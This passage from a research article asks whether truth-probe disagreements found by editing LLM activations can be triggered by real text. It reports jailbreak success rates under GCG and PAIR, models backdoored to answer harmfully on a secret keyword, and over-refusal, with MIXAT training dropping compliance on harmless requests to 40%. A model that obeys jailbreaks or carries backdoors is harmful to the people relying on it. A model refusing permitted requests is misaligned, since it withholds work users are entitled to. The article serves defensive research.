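In Llama 3.2 3B, methods that steered a single layer had an error above 1 at that layer, meaning their activations were farther from those produced by the instruction than the unsteered model's were. The error fell below 1 in later layers, so the model's processing there seems to have undone some of the mismatch. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained edits at every layer to imitate the instruction. From layer 10 onwards, the edited activations were closer to the instruction's than activations from different wordings of the instruction were to each other.

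Edited activations can therefore be very close to reachable ones, at least when researchers train them to be. A search for splits moves the activation towards disagreement between the probes, and nothing keeps it near natural states unless we add a penalty. So the results for single-layer steering are probably a better guide to what such a search finds. But they measure only the distance to the activations from a few particular instructions, and some other text might come closer.

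Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, explain mathematically why some edits can act just like added text. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, called values, from the tokens it can read. Suppose an existing token has weight 2 and value 1, and we add a prompt token with weight 1 and value 4. Together they contribute 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6 to the weighted sum and 3 to the total weight. We can get the same output without the new token by editing the existing one to have weight 3 and value 2. This works if an edit in some direction changes the token's weight but not its value.

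Zhu and Zhu's theorem gives an edit that imitates a given prompt token. We would need the reverse, a prompt that imitates a given edit, which the theorem doesn't provide. The theorem also concerns one layer at a time and holds the other activations fixed. When Zhu and Zhu tested how well the edits matched the prompts in OLMo 3 7B, the errors tended to grow as they imitated longer prompts or steered more tokens.

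### Counting the prompts

We can roughly judge whether close matches are possible by comparing the number of prompts with the size of activation space. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. In that space, a ball of radius 0.1 has 0.1^4096 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, because volume grows with the radius to the power of the number of dimensions. We therefore need at least 10^4096 points for every place in the larger ball to be within 0.1 of one of them.

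There are about 10^(5.1n) prompts of n tokens, so they can't cover the ball unless 5.1n is at least 4,096. This requires about 800 tokens. The answer depends on how close a match we want:

| Required distance, as a share of the ball's radius | Points needed, at least | Shortest prompts numerous enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^1233 | about 240 tokens |
| 0.1 | 10^4096 | about 800 tokens |
| 0.01 | 10^8192 | about 1,600 tokens |

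Below these lengths, most points in the ball are not close to any activation that a prompt can produce. The roughly 10^61 prompts of 12 tokens produce activations within 0.1 of at most one part in 10^4035 of the ball's volume. If we pick a point in the ball at random, we can be practically certain that no short statement produces an activation near it.

But activation-space searches don't pick points at random, and natural states don't fill a ball. Ying and colleagues estimate that natural states vary appreciably in fewer than 100 directions. If an edit stays within those directions, the same calculation requires only about 10^100 points, and there are enough 20-token prompts to supply them. Whether a text splits two probes depends only on the two probes' scores. Covering a two-dimensional disc takes at least 100 points, which is fewer than the number of single tokens. Counting can therefore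 show that most edited activations have no close match among short texts, but it gives almost no reason to think that text can't produce the split.

For prompts longer than about 800 tokens, there are enough possible prompts that every point in the ball could have a match within 0.1. But the prompts' activations may be crowded into a small part of the space, leaving other points without a match. There is some theoretical reason to expect crowding. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) describes "representational collapse", in which the last-token activations of different long sequences become almost identical. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that the last token's own contribution is increasingly outweighed as it draws on more earlier tokens.

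Measurements on ordinary text also give no sign that activations keep spreading out as prompts get longer. In GPT-2 small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the distances between activations grew with length at first and then levelled off. Von Strauss measured how far activations moved per changed token in Llama and Qwen models, using prompts of 16 to 512 tokens. For the pairs that moved least, this distance shrank as prompts got longer. That doesn't necessarily mean the activations were crowding together. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the distance per changed token would fall with length even if the activations stayed equally far apart.

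These samples contain at most about 100,000 texts, and optimized or garbled prompts might produce activations that ordinary text doesn't. No published study appears to have measured how close the best long prompt comes to an activation edited to make two truth probes disagree.

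## Does a weakness found in activations predict one that text can trigger?

Researchers have tested whether text can also trigger the harmful behaviour that editing a model's activations produces. Most of the evidence comes from latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well while an optimizer edits its activations. If this training also protects the model against text it never saw in training, the weaknesses found by editing activations probably overlap with those that text can trigger.

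### Training against the worst edit

Split the model at one layer. Let f be everything up to that layer, so that f(x) is the activations the model computes for text x. Let g be everything after it, so that g(f(x)) is the model's output. The loss L measures how far the output is from the answer y that we want, and is usually −log of the probability the model gives to y. LAT looks for the weights θ that achieve

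min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

where E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximum is an activation-space search with the loss in place of the gap between two probes' scores. In each round, projected gradient ascent finds a harmful edit δ for each example, and the weights then change so that the model gives the wanted answer in spite of it. Suppose a model gives y a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.11, and the worst edit lowers the probability to 0.2, which is a loss of 1.61. Ordinary training tries to reduce the 0.11, while LAT tries to reduce the 1.61.

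Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, but it changes the input x and leaves the activations alone.

In Casper and colleagues' version, the edit only has to move the model away from y. The targeted variant in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* instead uses the edit δ that minimizes L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), where ỹ is a specific bad answer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) combines the two goals by maximizing the loss on y minus the loss on ỹ, taking 16 gradient steps per edit and keeping each edit's length below 6. The targeted variant is closer to a search for splits, which also targets particular answers without knowing what text would produce them.

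The choice of layer matters because an edit near the output can produce the bad answer directly. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose early ones, layer 3 of 24 in one language model and layer 4 of 32 in another. The targeted variant edits four evenly spaced layers, and only at the prompt's token positions.

### Relaxed adversarial training

LAT grew out of a worry that some dangerous inputs are too hard to find. Evan Hubinger's 2019 *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* illustrates the problem with an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but an adversary searching for a bad input would have to find them.

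Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Christiano set two conditions for this change. It should still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and if the model fails on one, the adversary should be able to find that pseudo-input easily.

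These conditions are in tension. If the adversary may describe anything, it can describe "inputs on which this model behaves terribly", and no model could pass. Hubinger suggested weighting each pseudo-input by how likely it is to come up in use. If a situation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of arising and the model would misbehave in it half the time, it counts as a 1-in-2,000 risk.

In LAT, the edited activation takes the place of the pseudo-input. If a direction in the model's activations represents that the factors are present, an edit can move along that direction without anyone factoring the number. Casper and colleagues credit posts by Christiano, Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for the idea. But LAT has no equivalent of Hubinger's weighting, so an edit counts in full even if text is very unlikely to produce the resulting state.

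### What a relaxation can rule out

A relaxation replaces a set that is hard to search with a larger one that is easier to search. Let Q be a region of activation space, and let s(h) be the smaller of A's score and minus B's score at activation h, so that a positive value means a split. Then

max of s over texts whose activations lie in Q ≤ max of s over all of Q

If the right-hand side is negative, no text with an activation in Q can split the probes this way. If it is positive, Q contains a split, but the left-hand side could still be negative. Searching activations is therefore more reliable for ruling out splits than for showing that text can produce them.

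For linear probes, arithmetic is enough to rule out disagreement near a statement's activation. Suppose both weight vectors have length 1 and both probes give the statement a score of +2. Moving the activation by less than 2 can't lower either score to zero, so the probes agree on every text whose activation is less than 2 away. But a region this small may contain few other texts, or none. Enlarging it eventually brings in points where the probes disagree, because any two linear probes whose weight vectors aren't parallel disagree somewhere.

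A region shaped like the natural states can rule out much more. For example, if the second number of every activation lies between −0.1 and 0.1, it changes the scores of the earlier probes, with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), by at most 0.5. The probes can then disagree only when the first number is between −0.5 and 0.5, so we can rule out disagreement on all other texts, however far apart their activations are. This requires knowing the limits on the second number. We can measure them on ordinary text, but a garbled prompt might exceed them.

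If the model processes the edit before the probes read it, gradient ascent may miss the true maximum over Q, so we also can't rule out that some text in Q exceeds the value it finds.

Casper and colleagues argue that latent attacks might support stronger assurances of safety because they are a relaxation of input attacks. They say real inputs can't produce every latent state because the mappings between layers usually aren't surjective. Jiang and Haghtalab's proof contradicts this explanation for GPT-style models, where some states are unreachable because of the tokens, not the layers. The safety argument is also limited because edits of size ε cover only inputs whose activations lie within ε of the starting text's. An unforeseen attack may move the activations much further, so experiments would have to show whether training on such edits helps against other inputs.

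### Training on edits, testing on inputs

Early evidence came from image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) showed that networks adversarially trained on altered images were still easy to fool through edits to their hidden layers. The researchers set the size of these edits, ε, by measuring how far real attacks on images moved each layer, which ties ε to shifts that inputs can produce.

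On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a few rounds of LAT raised accuracy under attack to 53.8%, compared with 47.1% for more training on altered images and 47.0% for random noise in the hidden layer. Kumari and colleagues also searched for images whose activations came close to the harmful edited ones. This attack lowered the network's accuracy to 47.5%, almost the same as the 47.4% from a standard attack on the pixels. Weaknesses in the hidden layers therefore led to real images that fooled the network. The same may not hold for text, because tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can.

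Casper and colleagues tested whether LAT helps against failures that training doesn't anticipate. They implanted *trojans*, hidden triggers that make a model give a chosen wrong response, then trained the models further on clean data. They compared LAT with adversarial training on inputs and with random edits of the same size as LAT's. Since robustness often reduces ordinary performance, they measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between the two.

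On ImageNet photographs, LAT improved this area by 68% more than adversarial training did for 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch stuck on the image, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the photograph. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, the advantage was about 1% against both human-written adversarial examples and trojans.

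The text results are also weaker evidence about the difference between the two searches than they seem. Casper and colleagues used edits to the embeddings as their "input" attack to avoid a search over tokens. They therefore compared edits at one layer with edits at another, and neither method trained on attacks made of real text.

Adversarial training on pixels often made the image classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of attack. With Llama 2 7B Chat, LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding edits did when the clean data came from one collection of conversations, and worse when it came from another. Under some settings, all three methods, including the random edits, strengthened the trojans. So a model can become more resistant to edits while a weakness that text triggers gets worse.

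The targeted variant gives stronger evidence from text. Before training, GCG found text that made Llama 3 8B Instruct comply with a harmful request in 19.7% of cases. Ordinary training to refuse reduced this to 3.9%, and adding edits to the embeddings and four later layers during that training reduced it to 0.9%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of editing the later layers from that of editing the embeddings.

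For Llama 2, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* also included R2D2, which runs GCG during training and so trains on attacks made of real tokens. Training on edits to activations did as well or better on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model. For this kind of training, searching activations could largely replace searching text.

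The same work tested five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. The LAT adversary wasn't given the keywords and searched only for edits that made harmful answers more likely. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. For one of the five models, the score with the keyword present was −7.0 at the start, −1.3 after ordinary training on preferred answers, and 2.8 when that training included LAT. The scores improved for all five.

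This result is the most relevant to truth probes, because someone looking for a case where probes diverge also knows what outcome they want but not which words would cause it. But it doesn't show that any particular edit imitated a keyword. Training against many edits may have weakened the harmful behaviour in general, so that the keyword had less to trigger.

### Edits around one wording miss other wordings

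*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier method of training on embedding edits considerably improved robustness to attacks made of tokens. *MIXAT* (2025) found that the improvement depends heavily on the attack. In Llama 3 8B, training on embedding edits cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but PAIR, a method in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 67.5% of the time before the training and 70% after it. In Qwen2.5 14B, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 5%, while PAIR's fell only from 82.5% to 72.5%.

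A likely reason is that GCG keeps the original request and adds a string of tokens, while PAIR can change all the wording. The embeddings of a rewritten request may be so far from those of the original that they fall outside the region the edits covered.

The training method that *MIXAT* proposes starts from rewritten requests and then edits their embeddings. If R(x) is the set of rewritten versions of request x, it trains against

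{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

where x′ stands for the embeddings of the rewritten text. By default, half of the training batches start from rewritten requests and half from the originals. The researchers then tried seven ways of asking on each of 40 harmful requests, from simply asking to GCG and PAIR, and counted the requests for which at least one succeeded:

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
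|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Embedding edits | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| LAT | 97.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| Rewritten requests | 77.5% | 70% | 85% |
| Both combined (MIXAT) | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| MIXAT plus some GCG attacks | 7.5% | 15% | 5% |

The *MIXAT* team trained the models in the LAT row with public code. A LAT version of Llama 3 8B released by its developers did better, at 40%. The abstract reports less than 20% for MIXAT and more than 50% for earlier defences, but neither figure holds for Llama 3 8B.

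Including both kinds of attack also seems to matter more than how they are combined. When the team trained on rewritten requests and embedding edits in separate batches, the rate was 22.5% for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama 3. These rates differ from MIXAT's by three requests out of 40 for Zephyr and five for Llama 3.

Some of the robustness comes from refusing too much. MIXAT training reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance with a set of harmless requests, designed to catch needless refusals, from 98% to 40%. Zephyr's compliance fell from 98.8% to 74%. A model that refuses many things will resist many attacks, whether or not the edits used in training resembled any of them.

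The main reason to use activation edits is that they take less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes LAT as a way to avoid the computation that token attacks require. In *MIXAT*, training Zephyr on one GPU took 1 hour 40 minutes with LAT, 2 hours 5 minutes with MIXAT, and 16 hours with MIXAT plus GCG.

For truth probes, these results suggest starting an activation-space search from many statements with different wordings and contexts, rather than only making larger and larger edits to one sentence. If "Paris is in France" is part of a role-play or follows a page of argument, its activation may already be somewhere that no small edit to the plain sentence would reach.

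### Predicting how often text will work

Training experiments show that defences carry over, but they don't show directly that a successful edit predicts a successful text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) comes closer. It used five input attacks and six "tampering" attacks, which change a model's activations or weights, to test methods for removing harmful capabilities. The success rate of the tampering attacks predicted that of input attacks held out from the analysis, though it tended to overestimate it and seldom underestimated it.

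We would expect this from a relaxation, but the result is about success rates. If edits break one model more often than another, text will probably break it more often too, but a given edit may have no matching text. The tampering attacks also included changes to the weights, which have no counterpart in a search for splits because that search leaves the model unchanged.

In one case, a weakness found by steering did not predict the result of a prompt attack. Mishra and colleagues found that steering a LAT-trained Llama 3 8B model had a success rate of 0.910, while a prompt attack on it had a success rate of 0.000. Other text may still work on such a model, since at least one attack in the *MIXAT* tests worked on 40% of requests for the released LAT version of Llama 3 8B.

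Resistance to one kind of edit doesn't guarantee resistance to another, either. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions, which accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% for the top two in the original Llama 2 7B Chat. When the researchers attacked each model with an edit built from its own activations, the LAT model refused 17% of harmful requests, the original 20%, and a model trained on embedding edits 38%. They conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack, but the confidence intervals for the LAT and original models overlap, so the safer conclusion is that LAT gave no protection against it.

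How common the weakness is also matters. In the *MIXAT* tests, before any added defence, some text worked for every request on three of the four models. We could predict those successes without looking at an edit. An edit can help us predict whether text will work only if text sometimes fails, as it does in well-defended models, where Mishra and colleagues found the large gap.

### No direct test on truth probes

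Without a study that runs both searches on truth probes, any claim that text can trigger the disagreements found in activations is an inference from tests of harmful behaviour.

The inference from activations to text is weakest when the search edits the layer that the probes read. In LAT, an edit has to pass through the rest of the model before it can cause harm, so a successful edit shows that the model's later processing can turn the edited state into bad behaviour. An edit at the probes' own layer gives no such evidence, because the model doesn't process it before the probes read it. Searches that edit an earlier layer are more like LAT, because the edit passes through part of the model first.

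Models can also learn harmful behaviour from their training text, and people already knew of prompts that trigger it. There may be no comparable training text or known prompts for a disagreement between two rival probes. If the probes track the same property with slightly different weights, there may be no text that makes them clearly disagree, even though an edit to the activations can.

The closest existing material for a test comes from Jayabahu, who found disagreements between probes by changing the context, not by searching. In the game where a model should tell an ally the truth and lie to a rival, he fitted probes for the secret bit in Llama 3.1 8B under different versions of the prompt. Two of the probes were 100% accurate on new ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

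These probes would make a good test case because we know that text can make them disagree. Researchers could give both searches only the ally prompts, let one search edit activations at an earlier layer and the other change tokens, and check whether either finds the disagreement that the rival prompts produce. They would also need pairs of probes that no known text causes to disagree, to see how often the activation search gives a false positive.

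## How can a split found in activations be brought back to text a person can judge?

Trusted labels apply to statements, and an edited activation no longer comes from one, so it has no trusted label. Suppose we edit the activation of "Paris is in France" until probe A classifies it as true and probe B classifies it as false. The fact that Paris is in France doesn't make B wrong. The edit may have moved the activation to where the model usually represents false statements, in which case B is right. Or the new activation may not correspond to any claim, in which case neither probe is right or wrong.

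To get a label, we need a text that makes the probes disagree when the unedited model runs on it. The edited activation can guide the search for such a text, and it is probably a better guide if it lies near the model's natural activations. Most methods for keeping edits close to natural activations come from steering, where strong edits make a model write incoherent text.

### Measuring distance in units of natural variation

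Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the average, and counts each direction in units of how much natural states vary along it:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the natural states and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of their covariance matrix. Take activations with two numbers, x and y, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The formula becomes

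d² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²)/0.19

The two numbers nearly always rise and fall together, so the activation (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. Clipping each number to its natural range, as Casper and colleagues did, would leave both activations unchanged.

In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) used this distance to decide how strongly to steer. They collected activations from two groups of prompts, those on which the model behaved as they wanted and those on which it didn't. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, and kept enough directions to cover 40% of the variance. Within those directions, they measured distance to the first group's activations and set a cut-off that 95% of them pass. At each token, the method solves a quadratic equation to find the largest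 multiple of the steering vector that stays inside the cut-off, and adds it. If the activations in the two-number example follow a bell-shaped distribution, the cut-off is about 2.4, so (2, 2) passes and (2, −2) fails.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was steered to answer harmful requests. The limited edits produced the wanted behaviour in 86% of the cases where it had been missing, and the text had a perplexity of 5.4 (lower values mean more predictable text). A method without this limit never produced the behaviour, and its text had a perplexity of 27.5. However, steering at a modest fixed strength reached 75% with a perplexity of 5.0. Much of the benefit in this test therefore came from not steering too hard.

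Vogels and colleagues reduced the number of directions because Mahalanobis distance is a poor test of whether an activation is natural when there are many. Suppose activations have 4,096 numbers and follow a bell-shaped distribution in every direction. A typical natural activation then has a distance of √4096 = 64, and the 95% cut-off is about 65.2. If we move a typical activation 10 standard deviations in one direction, its distance rises only to √(4096 + 100) ≈ 64.8. This is still below the cut-off, although natural text would practically never produce such a value in that direction.

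But PCA can make an unnatural split look natural. Rival probes agree on ordinary labelled statements, so the difference between them may lie in directions along which natural states hardly vary, which PCA drops. The earlier probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) disagree at (1, 0.3) only because of the second number, which is always 0 in natural states. PCA would discard that number, and the edited activation would look exactly like the natural state (1, 0). We should therefore also compare the gap between the two probes' scores with its usual range on natural text. This check shouldn't be too strict, because a real split may well have an unusual gap.

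Mahalanobis distance also treats natural states as one elliptical cloud. *Genesis Steering* (2026) states the assumption that points at the same distance from the mean have the same density. If natural states form a ring, the mean lies in the empty middle, where the distance is zero even though there are no natural states nearby.

### Following a curve

Some activations produced by text form rings. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28. They averaged the activations for each correct answer, which gave one point per day of the week, and drew a smooth curve through the seven points. The curve formed a loop with the days in calendar order.

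They then steered from one day's point to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. Along the curve, the model's most likely answer moved through the days in order. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's unedited output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs were from it. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering along the first curve and 0.93 when steering along the straight line. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the straight line produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times as far from the second curve.

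They also searched in the opposite direction, for activations that make the outputs follow the natural output curve. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the values were only 0.47 and 0.24. An edit that produces natural outputs therefore tends to pass near natural activations, but not always closely.

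Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar effect in a small Llama 3.2 model that read lists of random numbers. The lists had a mean of 300 or 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. Steering in a straight line from the first mean towards the second produced predictions with a mean of 500 but far too wide a spread. Steering along the curve through lists with intermediate means kept the spread close to 100. Steering along the difference between two probes' weights also distorted the spread. Split searches could have the same problem, because the formula for the best edit moves activations in this kind of direction.

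This method is hard to apply to truth because "true" and "false" give only two points, and the smoothest curve through two points is a straight line. Days and means have a natural order, so researchers can collect many points along it. We could add statements on which the model's confidence varies, but nobody has shown that these form a useful curve for truth probes. Also, each weekday's point is an average over several prompts, and the points between weekdays come from the curve fit, so a given point on the curve may not match the activations of any actual text.

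### Pulling an edited activation back

A diffusion model can learn the shape of the natural states without assuming an ellipse or a curve. It is a network that learns to remove noise from examples. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained such models, which they call Generative Latent Priors, on one billion activations from web text. In training, they mix a natural activation h with random noise ε:

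z = (1 − t)h + tε

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The network sees z and t and learns to predict ε − h. Suppose an activation is the single number 2, the noise is −1 and t is 0.5. Then z = 0.5 and the right prediction is −3. Going from t = 0.5 back to t = 0 changes z by −3 × (−0.5) = 1.5, which recovers the original 2. The network never sees h or ε separately, so it has to guess, and its guesses lead towards activations like those in its training data.

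Luo and colleagues clean up an edited activation by mixing it half and half with noise, then using the network to remove the noise in 20 steps. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

One test of whether the network had learned what natural activations look like compared 50,000 activations it generated from noise with real ones. The test used the Fréchet distance, which is 0 when two sets have the same mean and covariance. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance between generated and real activations was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two sets of real activations and 6.91 between real activations and ones rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder. Because the distance depends only on mean and covariance, it can miss large differences in shape, such as the difference between a ring and a filled disc.

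A more useful test was to replace real activations with cleaned ones while the model read text. This raised the model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder. Cleaning also helped with steering. When Luo and colleagues steered towards an "evil" persona, text at strength 3 with cleaning was as fluent as text at strength 2 without it. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to models of protein sequences.

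The cleaning step offers a simple test of a split between truth probes. Given the edited activation (1, 0.3) from the PCA example, a diffusion model that has learned that the second number is always 0 should return something close to (1, 0), where both probes score 1 and the split is gone.

A split could also vanish because cleaning erases a real but subtle difference. We can estimate how often this happens by cleaning the activations of ordinary statements and counting how often each probe changes its answer. If a probe changes its answer on 20% of them, we can conclude little from losing a split. The noise is random, so it also makes sense to clean each edited activation many times and record how often the split survives. Luo and colleagues tested fluency and steering, and nobody has published this test on truth probes.

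Luo and colleagues' diffusion model also handles one token position at a time and has no information about the original statement. It may turn an edited activation from "Paris is in France" into a natural-looking one that belongs to another sentence, or one that doesn't fit the activations at the neighbouring tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss under the model might flag unusual activations, but they didn't test this.

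### Being close to natural states isn't enough

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* judges its edits by output quality, but an edit can give sensible output for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many common edits take activations away from their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore its direction. In other cases, it activates "hidden pathways", which produce behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. The paper reduces both kinds of shift with a penalty, in simple settings, but has no general way to tell them apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) gives one reason this is difficult, which is that nobody knows which edits to a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to test a method against.

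The problem is easier for linear probes at the edited layer, because we can see which part of an edit causes the split. We can remove the part of the edit that lies in directions where natural activations hardly vary, then score the activation again. If the probes still disagree, the split doesn't depend on that part.

### Using the edited activation as a target

Let h* be an edited activation whose split has passed these checks. We can use the token-swapping methods described earlier to search for a text s whose activation h(s) is close to h*. Mishra and colleagues searched in this way for prompts that matched steered activations and found none.

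Recovering a prompt from real activations works much better. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, did this with gradients in GPT-2 small, using the last layer's activations at every token of a 10-token prompt. Their method recovers one token at a time:

1. Start with the embedding of a random token, or with zeros.
2. Adjust the embedding by gradient descent until the model's activation at that position is close to the recorded one.
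3. List the real tokens nearest to the adjusted embedding, and run the model on them in order of distance.
4. Keep the first token that reproduces the recorded activation, or the nearest token if none does. Then move to the next position.

The method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with up to 1,000 gradient steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5%. SIPIT is better when the only goal is to recover a prompt, since it recovered every prompt in the comparison and was at least 27 times as fast.

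The advantage of the gradient method is that we can tell when it has failed. Słowikowski and Majewski added up the error left after choosing each token, and found that the totals for exact and failed recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. An edited target will almost surely leave some error, but we could still use the size of that error to measure how close the best text came. However, the method needs a target at every position, and a search for splits may give us only one edited activation, at the last token.

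Getting as close as possible to h* isn't quite the right goal anyway. Suppose activations have two numbers, A's score is the first and B's score is the second, and the target is (2, −2). One text produces (2, 0.5), which is 2.5 away, and both probes call it true. Another produces (6, −5), which is 5 away, and the probes split. The second text is the one we want. A better quantity to maximize would be

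min(z_A(s), −z_B(s)) − β‖h(s) − h*‖ − λH(s)

where z_A and z_B are the probes' scores, H is the cross-entropy that penalizes garbled text, and β sets how strongly the target attracts the search. We could start with a large β, so that the edited activation guides the search, and reduce it to zero as the search gets closer to a split.

The search also needs a good starting point. We could run the model on a large collection of sentences and start from those whose activations are nearest to h*. We could also describe h* in words, using one of the methods Luo and colleagues mention. The description might suggest statements to try, but we would have to run each through the model to see whether the probes disagree on it.

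### Searching a space in which every point is an example

Another approach searches only through a generator that turns every point into something people can judge, so nothing has to be converted back from activations. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) did this with faces in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They compared six neural networks with the same architecture but different training, to see which best predicts how different two faces look to people. A 3D face model generated images from numbers for shape and skin texture. They adjusted these numbers by gradient ascent to make the networks' predictions differ, and kept each number within two standard deviations of the average face.

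Separate groups of 30 people arranged three sets of face pairs by how different the faces looked. No network matched these judgments significantly better than all the others on random faces or on faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences. On the optimized faces, a network trained to estimate the 3D face model's parameters from an image beat the other five, and it did so again on a second optimized set. That network had an advantage because it had trained on images from the same face model that produced the test faces.

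For truth probes, we could search the internal space of a network that turns vectors into sentences. This is harder with text than with images, because tokens can't change gradually. Some of the generated sentences may also not make a clear claim.

### The whole procedure

We can combine these methods into a procedure that starts with an edited activation and ends with a label:

1. Start from many true and false statements in varied wordings. Edit their activations until A and B give opposite answers, with both scores well away from zero.
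2. Clean each edited activation with a diffusion model, several times with different noise.
3. Run both probes on the results, and drop splits that vanish much more often than ordinary answers change.
4. Search for text that comes close to a surviving activation and splits the probes when the model runs on it unedited.
5. Ask two people who can't see the probes' answers to write down what the text claims. Keep it only if they agree and the claim is either true or false.
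6. Get a trusted label for the claim, and compare it with the probes' answers.

Nobody has published a test of this whole procedure on truth probes. Searches like the one in step 1 work for harmful outputs, and Luo and colleagues tested the cleaning in step 2 on steering. Step 3 is only a proposal. Step 4 is the weakest, since prompt recovery has worked for real activations but not for steered ones. The human judgements in the last two steps have worked in experiments with digits, faces and sentence pairs, though people in those experiments weren't judging whether a claim was true.

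If step 4 succeeds, it no longer matters how natural the edited activation was, because the probes disagree on a real text and anyone can confirm this by running the model. Mistakes in the first three steps can waste computing time or miss splits, but they can't create a false one. A useful test would therefore compare this procedure with a plain token search, given the same amount of computing, to see which finds more texts that people can label.

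### How many labels does it take?

Choosing among 8 probes takes at least 3 error-free labels, and choosing among Burns's 1,024 candidates takes at least 10. We can reach these minimums only if each text splits the remaining probes in half. If every text we find separates one probe from the others, choosing among 8 can take up to 7 labels. An activation-space search can look for any split, but there may be no text that produces it.

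Real labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose two probes give opposite answers, we consider them equally likely to be right, and each label is right 90% of the time. After one label, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the probe that matches it. A second label raises the odds to 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%, if it supports the same probe. If it supports the other probe, the odds return to even. Each such label carries at most about 0.53 bits of information, so choosing reliably among 1,024 probes takes at least about 19 labels on average.

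This calculation assumes that the labels' errors are independent. Two people who share a misconception will make the same mistake, so their agreement adds little. The calculation also uses the labels' accuracy on the splits, which can be much lower than their accuracy in general. If one probe tracks truth and the other tracks what people believe, the splits will be mostly popular misconceptions. If labels were right on only 40% of those, they would favour the wrong probe 60% of the time, and adding more labels would make choosing the wrong probe more likely.

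In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) tested selection by disagreement on image and text classifiers. Their method trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Training makes every head fit the labelled examples and pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled examples to be statistically independent. Independence works better than opposite predictions because a head that reverses another's answers relies on the same feature. The method then ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, obtains labels for the top few, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

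In one experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. In the training data, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so the labels didn't determine whether the digit or the vehicle mattered. One label on an image where the heads disagreed was enough to pick the better head. In another experiment, the training photographs showed water birds only on water and land birds only on land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, accuracy was 7.0% with ordinary training and 82.4% with the new method, which used two heads and 16 labels.

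Lee and colleagues also give a number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to find the best of N heads:

m = 2 ln(2N/δ)/Δ²

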